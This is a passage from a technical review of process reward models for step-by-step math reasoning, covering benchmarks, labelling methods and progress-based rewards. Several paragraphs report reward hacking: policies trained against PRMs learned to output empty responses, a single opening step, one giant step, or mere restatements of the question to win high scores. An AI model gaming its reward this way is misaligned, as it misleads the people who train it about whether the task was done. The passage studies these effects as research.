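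Much of this disagreement comes from Math-Shepherd's PRM, which had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but the second-highest best-of-8 accuracy, 74.3%, ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 73.4%. Without Math-Shepherd's PRM, the published averages put nine pairs of PRMs in the same order on both tests and five in opposite orders. Seven models with such similar accuracies are too few to measure the relationship precisely.

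Best-of-N is still a reasonable test for someone who only needs the right answer, but it is misleading as evidence that a PRM can judge steps.

### Detecting errors when the answer is right

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that have wrong steps but reach the right answer. These offer the most direct test of whether a PRM judges the steps or predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether PRMs could find the errors in them. The three PRMs below all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

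| Training labels | GSM8K (7 cases) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 42.9% | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% | 38.2% |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 0.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Rollouts confirmed by a judge (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 42.9% | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% | 53.9% |

Averaged across the subsets, the PRM trained on human labels detected ten times the share of errors that the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data did. This average gives the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, but the gap is similar when every case counts equally. By that count, the human-label PRM detected 174 of the 521 errors (33%), and the Math-Shepherd PRM detected 19 (4%).

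The two training sets contain different solutions, and the Math-Shepherd PRM is worse at finding errors in general. Its low score could therefore reflect that general weakness and have little to do with the answers being right. The published figures are enough to check this. Every ProcessBench solution with a wrong answer is flawed, so subtracting the right-answer cases from the totals gives the detection rate for solutions with wrong answers.

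| | Human labels, wrong answer | Human labels, right answer | Math-Shepherd, wrong answer | Math-Shepherd, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.6% | 50.0% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 37.0% | 31.7% | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 30.6% | 28.2% | 5.4% | 1.2% |

The PRM trained on human labels found errors about as often when the solution's final answer was right as when it was wrong. When the answer was right, the Math-Shepherd PRM found errors about half as often on MATH and OlympiadBench, and less than a quarter as often on Omni-MATH. If errors in right-answer solutions were harder to spot, the human-label PRM should also have found them less often. The pattern fits a model that has learned to give high scores to any step that leads to the right answer, although the smallest of these rates is based on three detected errors.

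Zhang and colleagues also compared PRMs trained on their own rollout labels, judge labels and human labels. The PRMs' ranking in best-of-8 was the reverse of their ranking at detecting errors in solutions that reach the right answer. The rollout and judge labels covered the same solutions, so the choice of solutions can't explain why those two PRMs switched places.

Rollouts can still contribute to a PRM that finds such errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on rollout labels that agreed with a judge, found more of them than the PRM trained on human labels.

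### Why the last score matters so much

A PRM that forecasts success behaves differently at the last step, because by then the answer is on the page. Let *V*ₜ be the success probability after step *t* of a solution with *T* steps. If the policy that writes the solution is also the completer, then

$$V_t = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}\mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t\right], \qquad V_T \in \{0,1\}$$

The current success probability is the average of what it could become after the next step, and at the end it must be 1 or 0. In a solution that ends in a wrong answer, it may stay above 0 for many steps because the policy could still recover, and it is certain to be 0 only at the last step.

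This helps explain another finding by Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team, who looked at where several PRMs gave their lowest score in solutions from the best-of-8 test. Math-Shepherd's PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B and the two EurusPRM models, which are implicit PRMs, gave it to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score fell on a random step, the share would be 12.5% for eight-step solutions. The share was much lower for the Qwen team's own released PRMs.

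Whether the selection uses the minimum or the product, the lowest score largely determines which solution a PRM picks. These four PRMs were therefore often selecting solutions by how they scored the final answer, as an ORM does. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the practice of optimising PRMs for best-of-N. The labels alone could also produce this pattern, because a rollout label on the last step only records whether the answer is right. A low score on the last step can also be correct, if the solution goes wrong there.

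The same reasoning explains why PRMs trained on rollout labels chose answers best when Zhang and colleagues used only the last score. The last success probability already takes account of every earlier step, so adding the earlier forecasts can only bring back uncertainty that the rest of the solution has resolved. If the policy solves a hard problem 40% of the time, and a solution opens with two sentences restating the question, the success probability is 0.4 after each sentence. The product of the two scores is 0.16, which penalises the solution twice for the difficulty of the problem, although neither sentence contains an error.

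PRMs trained on human or judge labels did better when a solution was scored by the product or minimum of its step scores than by the last step's score alone. The last score may be high when the final step follows properly from an earlier mistake. Labelling also usually stops at the first error, so these PRMs have not been trained to score the steps after it.

### Does ProcessBench favour human labels?

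ProcessBench consists of human labels, so a PRM trained on human labels might do well because it has learned the habits of human annotators. This objection has some basis, since PRM800K and ProcessBench both focus on the first error and both can count a missing justification as an error. But if a step's conclusion is true, poor justification should not cause rollouts from that step to fail.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also concludes that process annotations are particularly important for doing well on ProcessBench. It reports a very low F1 for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, labels generated automatically in place of real annotations.

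One defence of ProcessBench is that it tests whether a PRM can tell if a step is correct, which is what developers usually claim a PRM can do. People who understand the mathematics are best placed to judge correctness, and a rollout that reaches the right answer doesn't make an invalid step valid. This argument has less force against Wang and colleagues, who defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. A low ProcessBench score shows that Math-Shepherd's PRM is unsuitable for finding errors, but not that it estimates this potential badly. Testing that would require comparing the PRM's scores with the success rates of fresh rollouts.

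The results also don't fit the objection, since a high score evidently doesn't require human training labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained without human step labels, outscored the PRM trained on PRM800K. The unsupervised PRM from Gadetsky and colleagues learned to locate errors without step labels or answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, given only a prompt, scored higher still.

ProcessBench's reliance on Qwen models may be a more important bias. Qwen models wrote 2,334 of its 3,400 solutions (69%), and another Qwen model set the paragraph breaks. Qwen solutions therefore give a PRM training data much like the benchmark, whereas a fine-tuned GPT-4 wrote all the solutions in the human-labelled PRM800K. This would have favoured the Qwen team's own rollout and judge labels in its comparison, but the human labels still came out ahead.

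PRMBench is more open to the objection than ProcessBench, because its cases are altered versions of PRM800K solutions, some from the training set. A PRM trained on PRM800K may therefore be tested on altered versions of correct steps from its own training data. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 58.3 for such a PRM and 47.0 for Math-Shepherd's. This gap is hard to interpret, since the two PRMs also started from different base models.

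### ProcessBench scores in 2026

The main recent figures come from GPRM and *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *LSR-Ben* tested both PRMs and general language models, and prompted the general models to find the first error.

| Model | Type | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (2024 result) | general model | 87.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | general model | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | general model | 81.0 |
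| GPT-5.5 | general model | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8 |
| GPRM-14B | PRM | 75.8 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | PRM | 56.5 |

The 2026 scores for general models were measured with extended reasoning turned on, which raised GPT-5.5 from 72.7 to 80.1 but Gemini-3.8-flash by only one point. Surprisingly, o1-mini, a small model from 2024, still has the highest score. The tests used different prompts and settings, so differences of a few points mean little. Universal-PRM-7B, for example, scored 77.8 here and 74.3 in an earlier comparison. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used a small set of labelled examples to choose its threshold for calling a step wrong, which may account for some of the difference.

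Newer general models may also be stricter than the human annotators. On their own benchmark, Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning, placed the error too early in 41.7% of flawed solutions. They count these cases as mistakes by the model. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, where the annotators often disagreed, the model could in a few such cases have found a real error that the annotators missed.

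GPRM-14B has the highest PRMBench score in its paper, 74.6, compared with 83.8 for people in the original study. It judges each step using the whole solution and its own verdicts on the earlier steps. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues argue that an exploratory step can look wrong until later reasoning shows its purpose. When they added the later steps to the input, the share of cases in which the model misplaced the first error fell from 37.6% to 15.7%. A PRM that relies on later steps can't judge an unfinished solution until something has completed it. Using later steps also brings back some of the ambiguity of rollout labels, since a model could mark a real error as correct because the solution recovers from it. GPRM's second training stage uses difficult examples from PRM800K, so OpenAI's human labels are still in use three years after their release.

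High scores in mathematics don't carry over to other subjects. LSR-Ben applies the first-error test to 3,595 human-labelled solutions in science and logic. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to an average of 37.4 on LSR-Ben, and the PRM trained on PRM800K fell from 56.5 to 18.7. Gemini-3.8-flash averaged 64.4 on LSR-Ben. The four best PRMs missed the first error in 52.7% of flawed solutions on average, twice the rate of the four best general models. The general models more often flagged a correct step before reaching the error. A PRM from SCAN, trained on denoised rollout labels, averaged 19.8, about the same as the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels.

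## Labels written by language models

The best general language models locate first errors more reliably than most PRMs, so developers can use them as judges to write training labels. Gadetsky and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to act as a strict judge, label each step with only a plus or minus sign, and mark every step after the first wrong one as wrong too. Other researchers have the judge write an explanation before each verdict, and some give it a correct reference solution for comparison.

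When a rollout recovers from an error, it can make the wrong step look correct. A judge avoids this problem by assessing the step directly, but it has to understand the step to do so. When Gadetsky and colleagues' judge assessed solutions one at a time, it missed more real errors and reported more false ones on harder problems. It located 37% of the errors in flawed GSM8K solutions but only 19% in flawed solutions to the harder Omni-MATH problems, and it accepted 75% of the flawless solutions on GSM8K but only 44% on Omni-MATH.

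A judge can also share the policy's weaknesses, and a model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may well make it again while checking the solution. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem and then scored them. The solutions it scored highest were right on 93.2% of 500 MATH problems, whereas a majority vote among the 12 was right on 95.2%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the figures were 26.3% and 33.3%. Rollouts are less vulnerable to shared weaknesses, because a completer that repeats the policy's mistake usually gets an answer that doesn't match the key.

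### Grading against a reference solution

A reference solution gives the judge some of the outside information that rollouts get from the answer key. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) prompt a language model to act as a teacher grading a student's work. For each step, the model explains its assessment, lists the relevant reference steps and sentences from the question, names the type of any error, and marks the step correct or incorrect. It grades the whole solution in one pass, and the prompt includes five example gradings.

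The steps of the two solutions need not correspond one to one. If the reference computes 10 − 4 = 6 candies and then 6 + 6 = 12, a solution may combine them as 10 + 6 − 4 = 12. About 20% of the steps the researchers labelled by hand had to be compared with more than one other step.

In one problem, four friends have dinner every weekend, two of them cook and the other two clean up. The question is how many ways there are to choose who does what. The reference solution counts four choices for the first cook and three for the second, then halves the product because order doesn't matter, which gives 6. The paper shows this grading of a student's solution:

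| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. There are four choices for who cooks, then three for who cleans | incorrect |
| 2. The order of the cleaners doesn't matter, only the pair | correct |
| 3. There are 12 ways in total | incorrect |

The paper's list of failures includes the same first step, which the judge labeled "correct". The judge matched the student's four choices with the reference's four choices for the first cook and overlooked the word "first". In another case, a solution claimed that the sixth digit in the decimal expansion of 6/7 (0.857142 repeating) is 0, and the judge confirmed this although the reference solution gives the digits. In a third case, the judge graded only three of a solution's five steps.

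Rizvi and colleagues checked the labels against their own on 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 MATH solutions. They used Llama-3-8B as the judge and also made rollout labels with Math-Shepherd's procedure.

| Share of steps labelled correctly | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SPARE | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| Rollouts | 87.3% | 76.4% |

Math-Shepherd's audit covered only GSM8K. These figures suggest that on MATH the same procedure mislabels nearly one step in four, at least with a completer of this size. The comparison may slightly favour SPARE, because the researchers also wrote 56 worked gradings for MATH, apparently for the same 56 solutions. When testing on a solution, they left its grading out of the prompt, but the prompt still included other gradings by the same people.

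The two methods have almost the same accuracy but make opposite errors. SPARE passed most correct steps, and most of the steps it rejected were wrong. Rollouts caught most wrong steps, and most of the steps they passed were correct. Invented numbers for 70 correct and 30 wrong steps show how this can happen:

| | Judge | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps rejected | 13 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Correct steps rejected | 3 of 70 | 17 of 70 |
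| Labels that are right | 80% | 80% |

Here the judge is too lenient and the rollouts are too strict, as expected when the completer often fails to finish a MATH problem from a correct step. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two. The Qwen team did this in its consensus filtering, using a judge that had no reference solution.

SPARE also took fewer tokens and less time to label a MATH solution, averaging 4,591 tokens and 15.5 seconds, compared with 10,569 tokens and 40.5 seconds for rollouts. The computation SPARE needs grows only with the combined length of the solution and the reference. However, SPARE needs a full reference solution for each problem, while rollouts need only the answer.

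PRMs trained on the two kinds of label chose answers about equally well. In a weighted vote among 256 solutions, SPARE's PRM reached 87.8% on GSM8K and Math-Shepherd's reached 87.7%, and both reached 35.4% on MATH. On ProcessBench, SPARE's PRMs were as lenient as the judge. On OlympiadBench, the PRM built on Qwen2.5-3B accepted 85.0% of the flawless solutions but located only 11.1% of the errors, and the one built on Llama-3-8B accepted 87.6% and located 3.3%. A model that never reported an error would accept every flawless solution, though Rizvi and colleagues emphasise their PRMs' high acceptance rates. The PRMs' training sets were about a sixth the size of the one Rizvi and colleagues list for PRM800K, so the labels may not be the only reason for the low scores.

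### Verifiers that write out their checks

*ScalePRM* (2025) trains some generative PRMs to output only verdicts and others to write a rationale before each verdict. Training a PRM to write rationales requires example rationales, but PRM800K contains only ratings.

ThinkPRM, from *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), and *R-PRM* (2025) get their examples from a more capable language model. According to Rizvi and colleagues, the researchers had that model write checks of solutions and kept only those whose verdicts matched the human step labels in PRM800K.

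Filtering a language model's checks against human labels takes few labels. ThinkPRM was trained on as few as 8,000, about 1% of PRM800K, yet it outperformed both prompted judges and score-only PRMs trained on far larger sets of step labels. One explanation is that the language model can already check mathematics to some extent, so the labels are only needed to pick out its successful attempts. Matching several labels is also strong evidence that a check is sound. If the verdicts were coin flips, a check of six steps would match all six human labels about once in 64 attempts. The filter can still let through a check that rejects a wrong step for a bad reason.

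Liu tested how well ThinkPRM-14B could choose among the 12 solutions from Qwen3-235B. It chose a correct answer on 93.6% of the MATH problems and 26.8% of the GPQA questions, doing worse than majority voting on both. On GPQA, it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones evidently did not carry over well to graduate science.

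GenPRM, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, uses no human step labels. The researchers started with solutions to 7,500 MATH problems and ran 32 to 128 rollouts from each step, with the most on the hardest problems. They then compared the completer's success rate after a step with its success rate before it:

$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}$$

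A step is labelled correct if this ratio is at least 0.8. Suppose the completer succeeds in 90% of rollouts before "17 × 4 = 78" and in 25% after it. The ratio is 0.28, so the step is labelled wrong, whereas a hard label would probably be 1. An error that the completer usually repairs would still be labelled correct, as with the similar ratio that Sun, Du and colleagues use.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote an analysis of each step and a Python program to test the step, and received the program's output before giving its verdict. Zhao and colleagues discarded every solution in which the model's verdict disagreed with the rollout label at any step. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 training examples.

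| Model | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| 7B model trained on the same data to give only verdicts | 60.0 |
| GenPRM-7B, one check per step | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight checks per step, combined | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight checks per step, combined | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted to find errors | 83.7 |

Writing out a check raised the 7B model's score by 15 points. The choice of label had a much smaller effect. Replacing the ratio with ordinary hard labels lowered the score from 75.2 to 73.2, and requiring a ratio of at least 1 lowered it to 72.3. Most of the benefit came from the written analysis, since a version trained without programs still scored 78.8 with eight checks.

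QwQ-32B wrote GenPRM's training examples and still scored higher than any version of GenPRM. The 7B version comes within about three points of QwQ-32B, which is useful for a developer who wants a smaller model. But GenPRM has to generate text for each verdict, while an ordinary PRM scores the whole solution in one pass. Zhao and colleagues found that when computation is limited, generating more solutions and taking a majority vote works better than using that computation to run GenPRM.

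### Labels from a model's own probabilities

A language model's probabilities can provide labels without any written verdict. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares how a step changes the model's score ℓ for the right answer *a*\* and for a plausible wrong answer *a*⁻:

$$\left[\ell(a^*\mid \text{with step})-\ell(a^*\mid \text{without})\right]-\left[\ell(a^-\mid \text{with step})-\ell(a^-\mid \text{without})\right]$$

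A step gets a high label if it moves the model towards the right answer and away from the wrong one. Labelling steps this way takes over 80% less time and computation than using rollouts. The method still requires the right answer, and because it measures progress towards that answer, it can undervalue a correct step that the model fails to use.

The unsupervised PRM from Gadetsky and colleagues, uPRM, needs no answer key either, only a language model's probabilities for the plus and minus signs. Suppose that in the multiplication example the model gives "plus" a probability of 0.95 after step 1. After step 2 it gives "minus" 0.7, and if step 2 has a plus, it gives "minus" 0.6 after step 3. The possible positions of the first error then have these probabilities:

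| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.7 | 66.5% |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 17.1% |
| None | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 11.4% |

An ordinary judge would choose step 2 and stop there. To train uPRM, Gadetsky and colleagues put about 13 solutions in one sequence, each with signs up to a proposed first error *jₙ*, and scored the positions together:

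$$S(j_1,\dots,j_N)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log p^-_{n,j_n}+\sum_{t<j_n}\log p^+_{n,t}\right]$$

Here *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities of the two signs given everything earlier in the sequence, and the first term drops out if the proposal is "no error". A sensible and consistent set of signs on the earlier solutions makes the later signs more probable and raises the score. Training the PRM then maximises

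$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{j_n\sim p_\theta}\left[S(j_1,\dots,j_N)\right]+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H\!\left(p_\theta(j_n)\right)$$

The entropy *H* is high when the PRM spreads its probability over many positions, and γ sets the weight given to *H*. The researchers used γ = 3 because with γ = 1 the PRM put almost all its probability on one position within 400 training steps, and with γ = 9 its predictions stayed close to random guessing.

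To stop the PRM from marking the same position in every solution, the researchers subtracted a penalty when more than about three quarters of the positions in a sequence were either the first step or "no error". The penalty prevents these extremes, but it can't correct a mistake that the language model labels as valid wherever it appears.

| ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
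|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as judge, one solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| 7B PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The last row is from the Qwen team's study. The gap is about ten points on GSM8K and MATH and 4.5 points on Omni-MATH, but it doesn't measure the value of human labels precisely, because the study's PRM started from a smaller model specialised in mathematics.

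In the best-of-8 test, uPRM averaged 60.1%, and a PRM with the same architecture trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. This is weak evidence that labels are unnecessary, because all ten PRMs in the test scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including Math-Shepherd's. uPRM's training solutions also reflect some human supervision, because OpenAI had chosen most of them for PRM800K using an answer key and a PRM trained on earlier human labels.

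Gadetsky and colleagues also used each PRM as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B. With the PRM trained on human labels, the policy soon learned to write empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM scored highly. With uPRM, the policy learned, later in training, to write one correct opening step and stop. For the equation |2*n* − 7| = 3, it only split the problem into two cases, and uPRM scored this 0.99.

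To find out whether the labels or the training procedure caused the difference, the researchers had uPRM label the solutions in PRM800K and trained a third PRM on these labels in the ordinary way. With this PRM, the policy no longer wrote empty responses, but it got high scores another way, by putting the whole solution into one long step. The researchers concluded that the pattern of the labels mainly determines which of these exploits works on a PRM.

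### Agreement between several models

Instead of using a trained PRM, Liu had several models solve the problem independently and took the most common answer. His panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each from a different developer. None of them saw the others' work or the 12 candidate solutions.

| Method of choosing among 12 solutions | MATH (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30) | GPQA (198) |
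|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across the panel | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| AceMath-72B-RM, an ORM | 95.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| Majority vote of the 12 | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 32.3% |
| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

The panel beat the ORM by five problems on MATH and the PRM by seven on GPQA, but neither difference is statistically significant. The panel also had an advantage, because its members solved the problems themselves and some are much larger than the trained verifiers. Having several strong models may explain the result as much as the agreement between them does.

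Liu's explanation is that independent models tend to give different wrong answers but the same right one. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models of one family and 0.47 across families. The danger is that all *M* models give the same wrong answer, and Liu derives how often this should happen:

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

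Here *a* is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and *s* is the chance that a model that answers wrongly gives the most common wrong answer. If four models have 80% accuracy, an *s* of 0.5 and independent errors, all four will agree on a wrong answer once in 10,000 problems. If their errors have a correlation of 0.47 instead, all four will agree on a wrong answer in 0.4% of problems, about 40 times as often.

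All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. When all four agreed, their answer was right 99.5% of the time on MATH but only 76.9% on GPQA, where the models shared mistaken conventions, such as a default unit for a chemical quantity.

Agreement on answers can replace a PRM for choosing solutions, but it doesn't show which step is wrong. The agreed answers can also replace a missing answer key. When Liu used the panel's answers to select training solutions for two small models, the models made most of the gains they would have made with the correct answers. Rollout labels could also be based on the panel's answers, but the panel's shared mistakes would carry over into the labels.

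### Proofs and professional work

None of these methods helps when there is no final answer to compare. A proof ends with the statement to be proved whether or not the argument is valid, so the usual rollout label is undefined.

A person or a model could grade the finished proofs instead, but the label would measure the chance that this grader passes a proof continued from the step. Suppose a model wrongly passes 10% of invalid proofs, and every rollout from a faulty step ends in an invalid proof. With eight rollouts, the faulty step gets a hard label of 1 about 57% of the time, because a single passed proof is enough.

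In formal mathematics, a program can check each step. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that verifies proofs written in its own formal language. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the result of Lean's check on each command in a formal proof as a step reward, with no human labels or rollouts.

*LeanPRM* (2026) extends this to proofs in ordinary language. A language model writes each proof together with a formal version, without feedback from Lean. Lean then checks every step, and a second model discards failures that come only from the formal syntax. The resulting 152,000 labels on 10,634 proofs record whether each formal step is valid, regardless of whether the proof is likely to succeed. A label can still be wrong if the formal step doesn't match the sentence it is paired with.

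A verifier built on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and trained on these Lean labels judged steps with 74.7% accuracy on 200 held-out proofs. The same model reached 60.3% when trained on the human labels in PRM800K and 48.2% when trained on neither. If Lean also labelled the held-out proofs, this test favours the verifier trained on Lean labels. That verifier also beat the one trained on human labels on three of four outside benchmarks, which is stronger evidence. It also selected better proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. PRM800K consists mainly of problems with short final answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well human labels on proofs would have worked.

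Professional work, such as a legal opinion or a market analysis, usually has neither an answer key nor a formal checker. People or a judge model can still label the steps, and an expert's own version could serve as a reference. But SPARE instructs the judge model to mark a step incorrect if it doesn't match the reference solution or the question. Two good legal opinions may rest on different arguments, so a judge model following such instructions could reject sound reasoning.

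Most experiments with judge labels outside mathematics still use questions with known answers. With 20 candidates per question, SPARE's PRM chose correctly on 43.7% of spatial reasoning questions, compared with 41.7% for an ORM. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the figures were 34.9% and 34.8%. VersaPRM uses judge labels in law and philosophy, but it also measures success by accuracy on questions with a correct answer. These experiments show that a judge can label steps in many subjects, but they don't test whether its labels are right when there is no answer to check them against.

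## Correct steps or useful steps: labels for search and reinforcement learning

Step correctness labels suit a reader who wants to find mistakes. Search uses step scores to choose which partial solutions to continue, and reinforcement learning uses them to change the kinds of steps the policy writes. Both usually aim for correct final answers, but a correct step doesn't always bring the solution closer to one.

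### The case for rewarding useful steps

Suppose a search can keep only one of two partial solutions to an olympiad problem. The first contains no errors but leaves the hard part undone, and the policy finishes it correctly in 5% of attempts. The second contains a small error, but the policy corrects it and solves the problem in 40% of attempts. A perfect judge of correctness would keep the first, although the policy succeeds eight times as often from the second.

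Correctness labels also give full credit to steps that make no progress. A policy can restate the question or introduce notation it never uses without writing anything false. PRM800K had a neutral label for such steps, but it usually counted as positive. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that PRM labels record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the model is on the right path.

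A clever substitution does little for a language model that can't use it, even if a mathematician would rate it highly. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that step rewards should favor steps that help the model reach the correct final answer. It adds that the model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there.

### Measuring progress

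Setlur and colleagues don't reward a step by the probability of success after it, because that probability depends on the position before the step as well as on the step itself. In one of their examples, a search chooses between two steps. One starts from a promising position and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and the other starts from a poor position and raises it by 0.20. If the search ranks them by success probability, it keeps the harmful step.

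They reward the change instead. With *V*ₜ as the success probability after step *t*, the progress made by the step is

$$A^{\mu}_t = V^{\mu}_t - V^{\mu}_{t-1}$$

μ is the "prover", their name for the completer whose rollouts measure the success probability. The prover can differ from the policy that writes the solution. Best-of-*K* provers are one family built from that policy. Each makes *K* attempts with the policy and succeeds if any is right, so its success probability is 1 − (1 − *V*)ᴷ, where *V* is the policy's own success probability.

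In an invented example, a small policy has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 47, and the policy starts with a success probability of 0.20.

| Step | Correct? | Policy's success probability after the step | Progress, policy as prover | Progress, best-of-4 | Progress, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We need the numbers divisible by 3 or by 5 | yes | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
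| 2. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5 | yes | 0.35 | +0.15 | +0.23 | +0.001 |
| 3. So 33 + 20 = 53 numbers qualify | no | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.48 | −0.03 |

The third step counts the six multiples of 15 twice. A correctness label gives the first two steps equal credit, while a progress label gives no credit to the step that restates the question.

The policy is a poor prover for reinforcement learning. Training on final answers already credits each step, on average, with its effect on the policy's own success probability, so adding the policy's own progress as a bonus only enlarges the same update. A very strong prover also adds little, because it succeeds from almost any starting point. In the table, best-of-32 barely distinguishes the useful step from the idle one. A very weak prover fails wherever it starts, which also leaves progress close to 0.

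Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one training update improves the policy. The bound rises with the variance of progress among the policy's possible next steps, and it falls if the steps that help the prover differ greatly from those that help the policy. A prover weaker than the policy can still provide high variance without such a mismatch. The proof assumes that training uses the exact value of every success probability.

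They first tested this on a toy task in which a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. With a suitable prover, training needed about a tenth as many samples as it did with final rewards alone. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave no such benefit.

### What progress rewards achieved

The full method combines two quantities into one score for a step:

$$V^{\pi}_t + \alpha A^{\mu}_t$$

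The first term is the policy's own success probability, and α sets the weight of the prover's progress. Setlur and colleagues used rollouts to train models, called process advantage verifiers (PAVs), that predict progress. Spreading the rollouts over many solutions worked better when they could run only a few, but running more rollouts per step helped when they could run many.

The search experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH problems. The search compared three possible next steps from each partial solution. Accuracy was 8% to 10% higher than when an ORM picked among finished solutions. According to the abstract, the method was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient, but the results section gives 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest.

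This comparison changes the search method as well as the reward model. A fairer test of progress uses the same kind of search guided by success probability alone as the baseline, and the combined score was 8 times as compute-efficient as that baseline. When Setlur and colleagues used the score only to rank finished solutions, the gain over the ORM shrank to about 4%. Provers of middling strength worked best. For the 2B policy, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32, and the 27B policy did better with the 9B model as prover than with itself.

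In reinforcement learning, training with PAVs raised accuracy over the starting policy by 11% for the 2B model and 15% for the 9B model, over 7% more than training with an ORM. It reached the ORM's accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The untrained 2B model was the best prover for both policies, even though each policy overtook it within a few updates. With search added, the trained policy solved some hard problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

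When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's success probability instead of its progress, the policy learned to write nothing but rephrasings of the question. In the invented example, best-of-32 has a success probability of 0.999 after the policy restates the question, so every restatement receives nearly the full reward even though its progress is 0.

The main comparisons are with ORMs and with plain success probability. They are good evidence that progress is a better training signal than either, but they don't include a PRM trained on human judgments of correctness.

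### The case for rewarding correct steps

A step with bad reasoning can get a high progress reward. Suppose the third step of the counting problem subtracts the six multiples of 16 from 53 instead of the six multiples of 15. The reasoning is wrong, but the answer, 47, is still correct, so the policy's success probability rises from 0.35 to 1. The step gets a reward of +0.65, though a person reading it would mark it wrong.

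Adding up the rewards doesn't help. The terms cancel in pairs, so the total progress of a solution depends only on its start and its end:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\mu}_t = V^{\mu}_T - V^{\mu}_0$$

If the starting probability is 0.20, the progress rewards for any solution that reaches the right answer add up to 0.80, even if it contains two errors that cancel. The first error gets a negative reward, but the second gets a positive one that makes up for it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) models outcome supervision as showing the learner only the sum of the step rewards. Progress rewards fit that model because their sum is the outcome minus a constant, but correctness labels don't, because the number of correct steps need not equal the outcome.

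This matters when people rely on the steps themselves, as students do in the tutoring case that Uesato and colleagues raised. People who use a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust the model also need the steps to be correct, and rewarding lucky errors does less to train a policy to write correct steps. Setlur and colleagues measured only final answers, so their results can't show whether training with progress rewards made the reasoning better or worse.

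Correctness labels also stay valid longer, because they don't depend on the current policy. Setlur and colleagues expected that updating the prover would help, but they got good results with a fixed one, so stale estimates of progress evidently don't have to ruin training.

### Predicting both

A reward model can keep the two judgments apart and combine them afterwards. Chen and colleagues built BiRM, which gives each step one score for correctness and another for success probability. They took the idea from A\*, an algorithm for finding the shortest route, which adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining. For a partial solution ending at step *t*, BiRM's score is

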